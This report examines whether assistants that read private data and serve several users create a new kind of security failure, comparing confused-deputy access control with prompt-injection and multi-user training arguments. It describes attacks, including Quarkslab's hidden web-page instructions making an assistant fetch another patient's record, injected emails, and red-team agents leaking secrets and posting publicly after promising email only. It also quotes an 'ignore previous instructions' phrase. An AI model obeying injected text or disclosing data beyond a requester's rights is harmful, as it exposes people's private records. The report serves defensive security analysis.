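# Giving a Language Model Private Data and Letting Other People Use It: Is the Security Failure New?

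## The arrangement, and the security ideas needed to judge it

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. An assistant built on one is more useful to its owner when it can read the owner's files, so people and companies connect assistants to mailboxes, shared drives, calendars and databases. Many then open the same assistant to others, such as colleagues in a chat channel, customers on a web page, or anyone who has the right email address or phone number. Some of these people are not entitled to see everything the assistant can read. When it reveals restricted information to them, private data has leaked, and specialists disagree about what kind of failure this is. Some consider it an access-control mistake of a kind that computer scientists had described by the 1970s. Others think language models introduce a new kind of failure, because it may not be possible to prevent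 a model from revealing a secret it has read.

In this report, the owner is the person or organisation who set up the assistant and whose private data it can read. An unauthorised user is someone who can message the assistant but has no right to some of that data.

### Assistants that several people can reach

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, is the clearest example. According to Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, it connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Microsoft Teams and other chat services, and it can access files, run commands and use a browser. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. Each agent had one owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord.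 Owners and non-owners wrote to it through the same channels. The failures included agents obeying non-owners and disclosing sensitive information. Because the researchers were invited to attack the agents, the study shows that such leaks can happen but provides little evidence of how often they do.

Companies sell a tidier version of this arrangement. Anthropic's Claude Tag puts the Claude model into Slack channels, where it works through accounts that an administrator created for it. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that when several people steer one assistant, no single person's permissions are always the right ones to use. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can therefore summarise a document in a channel for someone whose own account cannot open it. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* describes a similar design, in which the permissions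 of the connected company account determine what the assistant can read. In one-to-one messages with Claude, however, Anthropic runs the session on the user's own account, so Claude uses the permissions of the person asking.

That older pairing of one person with one assistant still shapes most of the software. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were organised around one user and came to involve more. It notes that standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role, whoever typed it. It identifies 118 distinct risks, 94 with empirical support, and the most common setting was the workplace. The review included only studies that reported a risk, so the counts show where researchers have looked.

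### How private data gets to the model

A model can use only its training and its context to write a reply. The context is all the text it receives as input, including instructions, messages and documents. Private data can get there by four routes.

The simplest way to give a model private data is for the owner or the software to put it directly in the context. OpenClaw keeps the agent's instructions and a profile of its user in text files and, as Shapira and colleagues describe, inserts those files into the context on every turn. A private remark in the profile is therefore in the context before anyone asks about it.

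Retrieval searches a document store and places the best matches in the model's context. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in an email assistant. The software converts each message and attachment into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It converts the user's request in the same way, finds the nearest items, and puts them ahead of the request in the context. This calculation does not check who is allowed to read each item. An assistant's long-term memory can work the same way, and *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines what happens when a note the assistant wrote while serving one person is retrieved while it serves another. If the note holds a password, harm occurs only if the model then uses the password and the other person's account changes.

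When a model uses a tool, it writes a request and ordinary software carries it out. Anthropic says that in Claude Tag, Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated environment for each conversation thread. Requests to outside systems pass through a proxy, which checks the destination against the administrator's rules and attaches a login credential if one applies. The model never sees the credential, which protects it, but the model can still receive any data the credential gives access to.

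The last route is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on private documents. This leaves their content in the model's weights (its learned numbers), so there is no separate document to check when someone asks a question. On the other three routes, ordinary code passes text to the model, and that code could first check who will see the answer.

### Dana, Eli and Fay

Suppose Dana owns an assistant that reads 1,000 documents, all of which she may open. Her colleague Eli may open 200 of them, and her client Fay may open 30, including 20 that Eli may also open. Only Dana may open the other 790.

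| Who will read the reply | Documents open to all of them | Documents closed to at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1,000 | 0 |
| Eli | 200 | 800 |
| Fay | 30 | 970 |
| Dana, Eli and Fay in a group chat | 20 | 980 |

An outsider can get information from the closed documents by asking the assistant. When Eli types a question, the assistant searches all 1,000 documents, and its answer can draw on any of the 800 he isn't allowed to open. This can happen even if Eli means no harm and doesn't know the document exists.

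People in a group chat can receive restricted information without asking for it. Eli may properly ask there about one of the 180 documents that he can open and Fay cannot, but Fay will see the answer too. Both vendors warn that everyone in a shared conversation can read the replies. Claude Tag has a check that can withhold sensitive results drawn from a user's own accounts, but Anthropic cautions that the check does not account for whether the other people in the channel have the same access.

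The author of something the model reads can also be an attacker. Suppose Fay emails Dana, and Dana asks the assistant to draft an answer. Fay has never addressed the assistant, but her words are in its context and she will receive what it writes. She could hide instructions in the email for the model to follow, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In the version that Bhatt and colleagues analyse, the attacker can only send email. Dana made the request and is allowed to read all 1,000 documents, so a check of the requester's permissions would pass.

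### The vocabulary of access control

Most of the terms for judging these cases come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the permissions. In this setting, it is the person or program on whose behalf a request is made, and whose rights should determine whether the request is allowed. An access control list names the principals who may access an object. Eli is on the lists for 200 of Dana's documents.

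A system can authenticate a user correctly and still get authorisation wrong. In the @ChatGPT design, a person's Slack or Teams account identifies who is asking, while the rights of the connected company account determine what the assistant can read from company tools. If Dana's assistant works this way, it may establish for certain that the message came from Eli. But the document store checks only whether the assistant is on the list, so it opens the file even though Eli is not.

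Two of the tutorial's design principles, least privilege and complete mediation, apply directly here. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the tutorial's first part, says that under least privilege every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. For Dana's assistant, that set changes with the task. Summarising her week may need all 1,000 documents, while answering Fay needs at most 30. Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. It also calls for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and for suspicion of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Storing answers can easily break this principle. Chen and colleagues cite an application designed for one local user but installed on a shared server. Two people ran it in separate sessions, but both sessions used a common store of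 saved results that did not distinguish between them.

The tutorial also discussed a harder problem, how to keep control of information after releasing it to someone entitled to it. ADEPT, a system of the period, labelled each file it produced with the highest classification of anything that went into it. This is an early form of information flow control, in which data carries labels that specify who may receive it, and ordinary code enforces them wherever the data goes. Saltzer and Schroeder called the mechanisms of their day rare and incomplete. An assistant's summary of forty documents raises the same problem of controlling information after its release.

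A trust boundary is the line between people or programs that may share data and authority and those that may not. Requests that cross it need authentication and authorisation, and data that crosses it should not be trusted by default. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws the line around the whole gateway, the server that links the model to its chat channels and tools. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, and users who do not trust one another need separate gateways. By that standard, Dana should not have given Fay any access to the assistant. MITRE's *Trust Boundary Violation* defines a more specific fault, mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure or message. Read literally, that definition covers any assistant whose context contains both Dana's instructions and Fay's email.

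### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In access control, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own broad rights to do something its caller had no right to ask for. The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. For this it gave the compiler a "home files license", a permission to write files in SYSX. The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One customer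 learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

No check had failed, and Hardy found a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse SYSX, because the name had not existed when the programmers wrote that code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. A special rule for BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed and needed revision whenever somebody added one. The code had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence.

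Hardy blamed the fault on the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's rights, because the customer had started it, and it had the licence. The licence was meant for the statistics and the customer's rights for the debugging output, but a request to open a file didn't specify which authority it relied on, and either was enough. Tymshare then added a command that let a program "switch hats" and choose one authority explicitly. That helped until some applications needed more than two, and there were other kinds of permission that had nothing to do with files.

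His own answer was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one ticket for STAT, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging file. A customer with no ticket for BILL would have nothing to hand over. (Hardy's company had built an operating system on this principle, which is worth remembering when he says that access lists cannot solve the problem.)

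Dana's assistant fits the pattern closely. It has her rights to 1,000 documents and a request from Eli, and the document store has no way to determine whose rights should apply. The label suits some products less well. The Cloud Security Alliance applies it to Claude Tag, because someone who cannot reach a code repository can ask Claude to read it. But an administrator who gives a channel access to a repository, knowing who is in the channel, has arguably authorised those people, whereas nobody at Tymshare had decided that customers could overwrite the bills. The deputies also differ, because programmers could rewrite the compiler to present the right ticket for each file, while a language model composes its reply from everything in its context at once.

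### Three meanings of "new"

Whether such a leak is new depends on what "new" means. It could mean that the leak had a cause the terms above cannot describe. If Eli reads a closed document because the search ran with Dana's rights, the leak is not new in this sense, since Hardy's terms describe it completely. A harder case is a model that has a document in its context for a good reason and reveals it to Eli despite instructions not to. An access-control engineer could still reply that the real mistake was letting the document into a conversation with Eli.

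A separate claim is that the known protections, when properly installed, do not stop the leak. Understanding a fault does not guarantee a working repair. At Tymshare, Hardy could describe his fault exactly, but the hat-switching repair still fell short. Testing the claim therefore requires experiments that put the defence in place and count the leaks that still occur.

Or the failure may be an old one that now happens more easily or more often. Tymshare's customer had to know the name of a particular file, whereas Eli only has to ask an ordinary question and the search will find the file for him. This could do a great deal of damage even if its cause is not new and no defence has become useless. Showing that it happens more often would require comparing how often people reached data they had no right to see before the assistant was introduced with how often they did so afterwards. A collection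 of successful attacks cannot supply that comparison.

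## The view that this is an ordinary access-control failure

Suppose Eli asks Dana's assistant what the company pays its staff and gets the answer. On the ordinary view, Dana made the mistake earlier, when she added the assistant to a chat channel with Eli in it. The assistant could open 1,000 documents, and it began taking requests from someone who could open only 200 of them. On this view, a model less likely to reveal salaries would only have hidden the mistake for longer.

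The salary question comes from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), which defines a confused deputy failure as one where an agent accesses a resource for a user, and the agent has permission to access that resource but the user does not. Dana could have used the access control lists to identify every document that the agent could access but Eli or Fay could not, before anyone typed a question.

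The paper still describes the fault as the agent's failure to recognise whose permissions should apply. Defenders of the ordinary view can explain the fault without referring to the agent. If a plain search box replaced the model and was still logged in as Dana, Eli could type "salaries" and get the same file, which any engineer would file as a permissions bug.

Much of the recent literature agrees that the principles involved are not new. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and wrote that none of the individual principles they surveyed is new, though they think agents combine old problems in a way that existing mechanisms do not address. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the confused deputy is not specific to AI, but adds that language models are especially prone to it because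 developers generally do not train them to question a user's authority. That would make the mistake more frequent, but its cause would be the same.

### Hardy's compiler, part by part

The comparison with Tymshare's compiler holds up well in detail.

| | Tymshare | Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The assistant and the software that runs its searches |
| Caller | A customer | Eli |
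| What the caller supplies | A file name for debugging output | A question |
| The deputy's own authority | The licence to write in SYSX | Dana's access to the document store |
| Legitimate reason for it | Recording usage statistics | Working for Dana |
| What the caller should not reach | The billing file | 800 closed documents |
| Check that ran | May the compiler write here? | May the assistant open this? |
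| Missing check | May this customer write here? | May Eli open this? |

Tymshare gave new authority to a program that already had many callers, whereas Dana let new callers use a program that already had authority. Despite the different order, both ended in the same position, and neither had touched the code that later did the damage. Hardy remarks that foreseeing the problem would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

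Hardy also describes Tymshare's attempts to fix the problem. The rules for when a program could open a file kept growing, and the last time he wrote them down they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission opened a hole in some program that had been secure, and each new restriction stopped a legitimate program from working. An owner builds the same sort of list by telling an assistant not to discuss salaries, then not to mention the merger to clients, then to make an exception for the finance team. The owner's rules are also written in ordinary language, which has no fixed meaning.

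The cases differ in that Tymshare lost its billing records and presumably noticed, whereas a leaked document stays where it was and Dana may never find out about the leak. Eli also doesn't have to name a file, as the customer did, but this changes little for the ordinary view, because a check on Eli's rights would block access to the file whoever had picked it.

### The medical assistant that accepted any patient number

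A demonstration by the security company Quarkslab shows that the missing check belongs in the tool the assistant uses to fetch data. The company built a deliberately faulty website where patients log in, see their records and ask an assistant about them. The assistant's tool for fetching a medical history takes only a patient number and returns whatever the database holds under that number.

Quarkslab logged in as patient 1 and asked the assistant for another patient's history by number, and the assistant fetched it. The site had authenticated patient 1 correctly, but the tool that fetched the history never used the result. Web developers have known this bug for years as "insecure direct object reference". A web page with no language model has the same bug if it loads any record whose number appears in its address.

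Telling the model the rule, which is the obvious fix, did not reliably protect the records. Quarkslab added a sentence to the system prompt (the software's standing instructions to the model) limiting the model to the logged-in patient's records. The same request then failed, and a developer who tested only that request could easily have stopped testing. But when Quarkslab gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study that contained hidden instructions, the assistant fetched the other patient's record again.

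The added sentence changed the model's behavior, but it wasn't a security boundary, because the model still made the decision and the attacker's text could influence the model. The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and Quarkslab gives no success rates, so it is poor evidence of how often the attack would work on a current model. The argument about the design doesn't depend on that rate, because as long as the tool accepts any number, records stay private only if the model chooses the right one every time.

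Quarkslab's repair was a few lines of code inside the tool. When a patient logs in, the server stores that patient's number in the session, which the model cannot alter. The repaired tool compares the patient number the model requests with the stored one and refuses if they differ. A shorter version removes the patient-number input, so the tool always fetches the history of whoever has logged in. Quarkslab then restored the weaker system prompt and repeated the hidden-instruction attack, and the tool refused. Hardy had complained that at Tymshare, telling the compiler which file to use and authorising it to use that file were separate arrangements. With the shorter repair, the login both selects the patient's history and authorises access to it.

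This was an easy case because each patient may see only one record, so the rule only has to check whether two numbers match. A doctor using the same site would need a rule that checks a list of the patients in the doctor's care. Somebody would have to keep that list current, but hospitals already had to do this before they had AI assistants.

The check is also often missing. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checked whether a particular call was allowed with the values the model had filled in. (The "capabilities" in the title are the tools an agent is given, and have little to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense.)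 In a test on LangChain with a mock payment system, the default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic then put a checker between the model and the tool, with a list of approved accounts that the model could not edit, and the checker blocked the same call. It also blocked all 48 calls in a prepared set of evasions and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could adapt to each refusal, and it allowed all ten harmless calls.

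Better models help. In a companion test of hidden instructions, fifteen flagship models attempted the unauthorised action in 19% of trials on average, against 60% for twelve cheaper ones. Someone who holds the ordinary view can accept this and still insist on the checker, because 19% is far too high a failure rate for access control. However, the checker governs only calls to tools, not the text that the model sends to a user. To stop a leak in a reply, the check has to come before the data reaches the model, as it did in Quarkslab's repair.

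### One trust boundary per gateway

OpenClaw's security policy follows this view. Its documentation describes most failures as simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority, so the project treats the choice of who can message it as the security decision and relies on the model's judgement last.

Each conversation on a gateway has a session key, a label that directs messages to the right history. According to OpenClaw, this key is not an authorisation token. It keeps Eli's chat apart from Dana's in normal use, but it does not limit what the agent may do for Eli. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can list, search and read the transcripts of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' conversations.

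The project also publishes a list of the kinds of report it closes without action. These include complaints that a session key fails to enforce per-user permissions, and attacks that assume hostile users on one shared gateway. They also include prompt injection alone, unless it gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This is consistent when the person doing the injecting is already inside the boundary, because they already have the agent's authority and gain no new rights by getting the agent to do something. By the same standard, when agents obeyed non-owners in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the mistake was to let non-owners write to them.

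The reasoning is weaker for Fay's email because she may never have had permission to message the agent, in which case nobody decided to trust her with its authority. But the exclusion, read literally, still applies if her hidden instructions make the agent misuse a tool it is allowed to use. A project can reasonably decline to treat this as a bug in its code, since no setting failed, even though Dana has lost the document.

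OpenClaw's description of who belongs inside the trust boundary changed during 2026. In May, OpenClaw said its guidance was for a "single-user, personal-assistant model". By September, it was describing a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and it listed group chats as a supported use. But the May guidance already allowed a company team to share an agent if everyone was in the same trust boundary and the agent had its own machine and accounts and did only company business. Neither version supported use by mutually hostile users.

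OpenClaw had meanwhile moved towards sharing. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) describes shared sessions in which an owner or administrator decides whether another person may read, suggest changes, work in a draft or take part directly. These controls look much like a permission system, but the developers warned that they were not a security boundary.

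### Products that exist to be shared

It is fair to tell Dana that she should not have shared her assistant, because she could have kept it to herself. But a clinic can't follow that advice if its assistant exists to serve patients who must not see one another's records.

United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* calls OpenClaw's single-user design correct for one person's machine but a security failure at organisational scale. It warns that the default session mode put all conversations in a shared deployment into one context, which exposed one user's history, files and access keys to another. The developer liyouqi tried to separate users inside one OpenClaw process, then read the documentation and concluded that the software had no bug and that this was the wrong layer at which to separate them. For groups of five to twenty people, liyouqi settled on running several isolated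 copies on one machine.

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* likewise recommends that hosting companies give each customer a complete instance, with its own credentials, stored data and chat accounts. This works if each customer's credentials open only what that customer is allowed to read. Eli's own copy cannot leak the other 800 documents if its account can open only his 200, but if it were connected to Dana's account, it would leak the same documents the shared copy did. Separate copies also don't help a group that wants one assistant in one conversation, where Dana, Eli and Fay all read the same reply.

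The project has since started building for the people it used to turn away. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) says that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default, and announces a separate platform with support for multiple tenants and "hard security boundaries". At the time of the announcement in late September, the platform was ready only for internal pilots, and an explanation of how its protections work together was still to come. The announcement is therefore better evidence that organisations want to share these agents than that the project has made sharing secure. Still, it is hard to keep calling sharing a misuse of the product now that the project has an edition for it.

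Those who hold the ordinary view therefore need a better remedy than not sharing the assistant. Quarkslab's fix is to share it but check every access against the rights of the person asking. A clinic can do this, even though its patients have no accounts on the database. Some program must have rights over everyone's records, and that program should do the checking.

The access-control view risks being true by definition, because after any leak a defender can say that the document should never have entered the conversation. That claim is informative only if some set of permissions would have stopped the leak and still let the product do its job. The clinic's assistant meets that standard, because patients lost nothing useful when Quarkslab repaired the tool. It is less clear which permissions would work when Dana wants help writing a reply to Fay that depends on a contract Fay may not read,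 and wants to share only one of the contract's dates.

### Whether capabilities remove every confused deputy

Hardy thought capabilities would end the problem, and if he was right, the ordinary view would offer a complete solution. Rajani, Garg and Rezk tested the idea mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a small programming language and ran it under two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks each write when it happens. Under capabilities, code can never obtain a capability for a location it has no right to write to.

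They then defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. For every protected location, it must be true either that the attacker cannot change the value that ends up there, or that the attacker could have written that value directly. A deputy is confused if the attacker can influence a location only through it.

Capabilities stop the attack by Hardy's customer, but other attacks get through. In one, the deputy rightfully holds its own ticket for a protected location and copies into that location a value from a place where the attacker can write. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes a visitor's hostile text on to a database. In another, the attacker only sets a switch to true or false, and the deputy writes 41 or 42 to the protected location depending on the setting. The attacker supplies neither the location nor the value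 written there, and so hands over no ticket that a capability system could refuse.

They prove that capabilities stop every attack if trusted code never holds one for anything the attacker wants to change. But they concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. It would also make an assistant nearly useless, because an assistant's value lies in its access to things that matter.

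The proof covers only writing, because the language lets code use any read ticket it holds. It does not settle what happens when Eli reads a closed document. It is relevant to an assistant that updates Dana's calendar after reading Fay's email, because Fay cannot edit the calendar but her words still determine what goes into it. A similar problem seems likely for reading. Dana can properly give the assistant a ticket for the contract while it drafts the reply to Fay, but the ticket does not control which sentences end up in the draft.

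Full provenance tracking does stop every attack in their language. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, including through switches, and blocks the write if that source has no right to the location. This also stops some harmless programs. Some influence is legitimate, so the system needs exceptions. For example, a customer's bill ought to depend on the size of the program that the customer submitted. Programmers have to mark such code as endorsed to exempt it from the check. A language model would soon need many exceptions. Any word in the context may affect any word of the output, so once the assistant has read Fay's email, a cautious system would have to treat everything the assistant writes next as influenced by Fay.

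These results support the ordinary view's explanation of the failure more than its proposed fix. The switch attack needs only a few lines of code and no model, so influence without an explicit request predates language models. But capabilities alone are not enough to prevent it.

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, finds a related gap in tasks with several steps. Suppose Eli's request starts with authority C₀, the right to read his 200 documents. Gallo requires each later step to carry no more authority than the step before it, written Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ. If the assistant calls a search service, which then calls a summariser, neither service may use a document outside the 200, even if its own login opens all 1,000. A check of the login alone cannot enforce this, because the assistant may present the same credential for the same file on Dana's behalf and on Eli's, and the only difference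 is which request led to it.

Gallo's guarantee applies only to actions that the software presents as part of Eli's request. To prevent the request from having other effects, the system must also check every access and trace each effect to the request that caused it. An assistant can violate both requirements without contacting the document store. If it read a closed document for Dana in the morning and the text is still in its context when Eli writes in the afternoon, it can repeat a line to him without reopening the document, so there is no access for the system to refuse.

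## The view that language models add a failure of their own

An access-control engineer would say that the mistake in that last case was leaving Dana's text in the context when Eli began to write. People who hold the opposing view say that leaving it there was dangerous because of how a language model works. A bank's server may keep thousands of customers' balances in memory, but its code selects which balance each customer sees. A language model has no code that selects which parts of its context may appear in a reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

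Four separate arguments support this view, and they do not all show that the failure is new in the same sense.

### Why a database can tell a name from a command

Instructions and data reach a model as one stream of text, so nothing inside the model can verify who wrote which part. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published this argument in December 2025 in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that has a dependable fix.

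Programs use a language called SQL to send requests to databases. Suppose a website looks up a balance by inserting the name a visitor typed between quotation marks in a fixed piece of SQL. If a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`, the quotation mark after "tom" ends the name, and the database runs the rest as part of the command. The rest adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's balance.

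Developers prevent this with a prepared statement. As OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains, the developer writes all the SQL first, with a question mark where the name will go, and passes in the name later. By then the command is fixed, so the database looks for a customer whose name is the whole string, quotation marks included. The fix works even against input nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

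A model's context has no equivalent of that question mark. According to David C, a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling it to approve the application. The request and the hidden sentence are both text for the model to continue from. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to favour the recruiter's words, but neither method enforces the distinction between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he thinks they can only limit the damage from this one.

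Chat software does put markers around each piece of text in the stream to give it a role, such as "user" for a person's message or "tool" for a fetched web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far these markers affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical web text in the markers for each role and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from that activity. Because only the markers differed, the probe could learn only their effect.

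They then applied the probe to 200 real conversations in each of four models. When they put tool markers around users' messages, the probe still rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be user text, and never more than 20% likely to be tool text. The style of the text affected the rating more than its label did. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

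Dana has the same problem. Her chat software can identify Eli as the sender of a message because he logged in. But the model may receive that fact only as the word "Eli" in front of the message, and Eli can type a line that looks like a message from Dana.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the argument into a theorem. They require that a model's decisions to refuse a request or authorise a tool depend on what an untrusted message means, and never on how its author worded or encoded it. Their first step concerns a detector that must decide from the model's internal representation whether text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is

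½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sources' representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical, which makes the detector no better than a coin toss, and 1 if they never overlap. Instructions and ordinary messages share words such as "you" and "should", so their representations overlap at the level of single words and some error is unavoidable. The proof assumes that they also overlap in the model's deeper layers.

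The second step is that any message can be reworded in a practically endless number of ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee the property they require.

This result is weaker than "impossible" suggests, because a model could behave correctly on every message it receives even if nobody could guarantee it in advance. A model that refused everything would satisfy the paper's definition. In the paper's small trial, two models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques. The theorem also does not cover systems in which a program outside the model authorises the tool calls, as in Quarkslab's repaired tool.

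Pant and colleagues also describe a similar, older weakness in ordinary computers, which keep code and data in the same memory. For decades attackers exploited this with buffer overflows, in which data spills into memory that the machine will run as code. No single fix ended the problem. Engineers added checks on the length of input, then compilers that detect overwritten memory, processors that block data from running as code, and programming languages that rule out the bug. Containing the problem took about thirty years, and attackers found ways around several of the fixes.

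Prompt injection may follow the same course, but the comparison is weak because a processor can be stopped from running data with little downside, whereas people want an agent to follow some of the instructions it finds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of an agent that learns to use a web service from the service's own documentation. Databases have a small version of this problem. OWASP notes that a prepared statement cannot accept a table name from a visitor, so the developer has to list the permitted names. But nobody could list every instruction that an agent might properly take from a web page.

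People also follow instructions from impostors. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, describes a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. But Schneier and Raghavan think people resist better than models because they weigh several kinds of context, stop when something feels wrong, and can ask a manager. In their example, a drive-through worker would refuse a customer who ordered a burger and then told the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They add that nobody knows how much of the models' weakness is inherent and how much comes from training.

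Computers treated data as commands long before language models existed, so this argument does not establish a new cause. It does support the claim that a known protection fails, because nobody has a reliable equivalent of the prepared statement inside a model. A check outside the model is unaffected. The argument is also barely relevant to Eli's question about salaries, which contains no disguised command. Even in a database, as OWASP warns, a prepared statement will fetch a value for a visitor who is not allowed to see it, if the application is allowed to read it.

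### Several people in one "user" role

A model that can't verify who is speaking might still learn to serve several people sensibly when each message is labeled with the right name. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training doesn't teach this. The paper starts with the chat template, the format that software uses to arrange messages for the model.

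| Template | Roles available | Where messages from Dana and Eli go |
|---|---|---|
| Single user | System, user, assistant | Only one person writes |
| Several users, serialised | System, user, assistant | Both go in the user role, with a name typed before each |
| Several users, native | System, user A, user B, assistant | Each person has a role |

None of the interfaces to the 26 models tested offered separate roles for different people, so the tests had to use the serialised format. The model then has to work out from the text where Dana's message stops and Eli's starts, and whose instructions take priority.

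The training follows the same pattern. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a conversation and a good reply, and adjust it to make that reply more likely. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model to assign a single number, the reward r(x, y), to reply y in conversation x. The reward is meant to be higher for the reply people preferred, and developers train the assistant to produce replies with high rewards.

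Suppose Eli asks what a colleague, Dana, earns. Disclosure is worth +1 to Eli and −5 to Dana, and a refusal is worth 0 to both. A rater who compares the two replies and sees only a user with a question may consider Eli's interests alone and prefer disclosure, 1 to 0. If the rater also counted Dana's interests, disclosure would score −4 and the refusal would win.

But −4 is also a single number, so the problem cannot be the single reward as such. The objective that Yang and colleagues propose instead is itself a weighted sum of what each reply is worth to each person:

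w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

They add a hard rule that limits who may receive which information. They say standard training leaves out both this rule and the separate value for each person. Developers could add both. The account also relies on training recipes published in 2022 and 2023, which are weak evidence of how the leading companies train their models now.

A clerk who had always worked for one manager might also do badly at first when moved to a shared reception desk. Most clerks would improve with instruction and practice. A program written for one user can have the same fault when somebody installs it on a shared server.

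If single-user training were the main cause of leaks, models should leak less when the other users are removed from the conversation. Yang and colleagues reran their access-control tests on four models with only the attacker speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less, but the other three leaked more, apparently because the presence of legitimate users had helped them follow the access rule.

This argument therefore supports only the claim that an old failure now happens more easily. Developers who want a shared assistant start with a format that has no place to record who is speaking and a model that has probably had little training in serving people whose interests conflict. Both the format and the training could change. Separate roles for Dana and Eli would make it clearer who said what, but the roles would still be labels in the same stream of text, and the results from Ye and colleagues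 suggest that a model can mistake a convincing imitation of a role for the real one despite the label.

### Whom the agent serves and who can see the channel

Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from how their OpenClaw agents behaved, and explain the failures by three things the agents lacked.

One was a stakeholder model, a coherent representation of whom an agent serves, whom it deals with, who else its actions might affect, and what it owes each of them. OpenClaw's instructions name an owner, but the agent cannot verify that a message comes from that person. Shapira and colleagues write that in practice, agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively.

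The agents also lacked a self-model, which would let them recognise when a task exceeded their competence and hand control to their owners. They could install software and rewrite their own configuration, but Shapira and colleagues judged them reliable only at well-defined subtasks.

The agents also lacked a private place to work. OpenClaw can hide a model's reasoning from the chat, but agents still disclosed secrets in the files they wrote, in summaries of tool output, and in posts to the wrong channel. One agent said it would reply only by email, then posted about the matter in a public Discord channel.

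The last of these is the hardest for the ordinary access-control view to explain. Suppose Dana's assistant is allowed to read a private note and to post in the team channel. If it posts the note there, each action passes its own check, but together they leak the note.

Shapira and colleagues divide such failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different design. They call prompt injection fundamental because a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. Some failures are partly contingent and partly fundamental. Setting up a private workspace is ordinary engineering, but an agent may still treat a workspace as private when other people can see it. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this weakness would remain even after engineers set up a private workspace.

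The evidence is indirect. Shapira and colleagues explicitly make no claims about the agents' inner representations, and inferred the missing models from the agents' behaviour. That behaviour was also mixed, since one agent rejected more than fourteen attempts to gain authority with fake tags and similar tricks.

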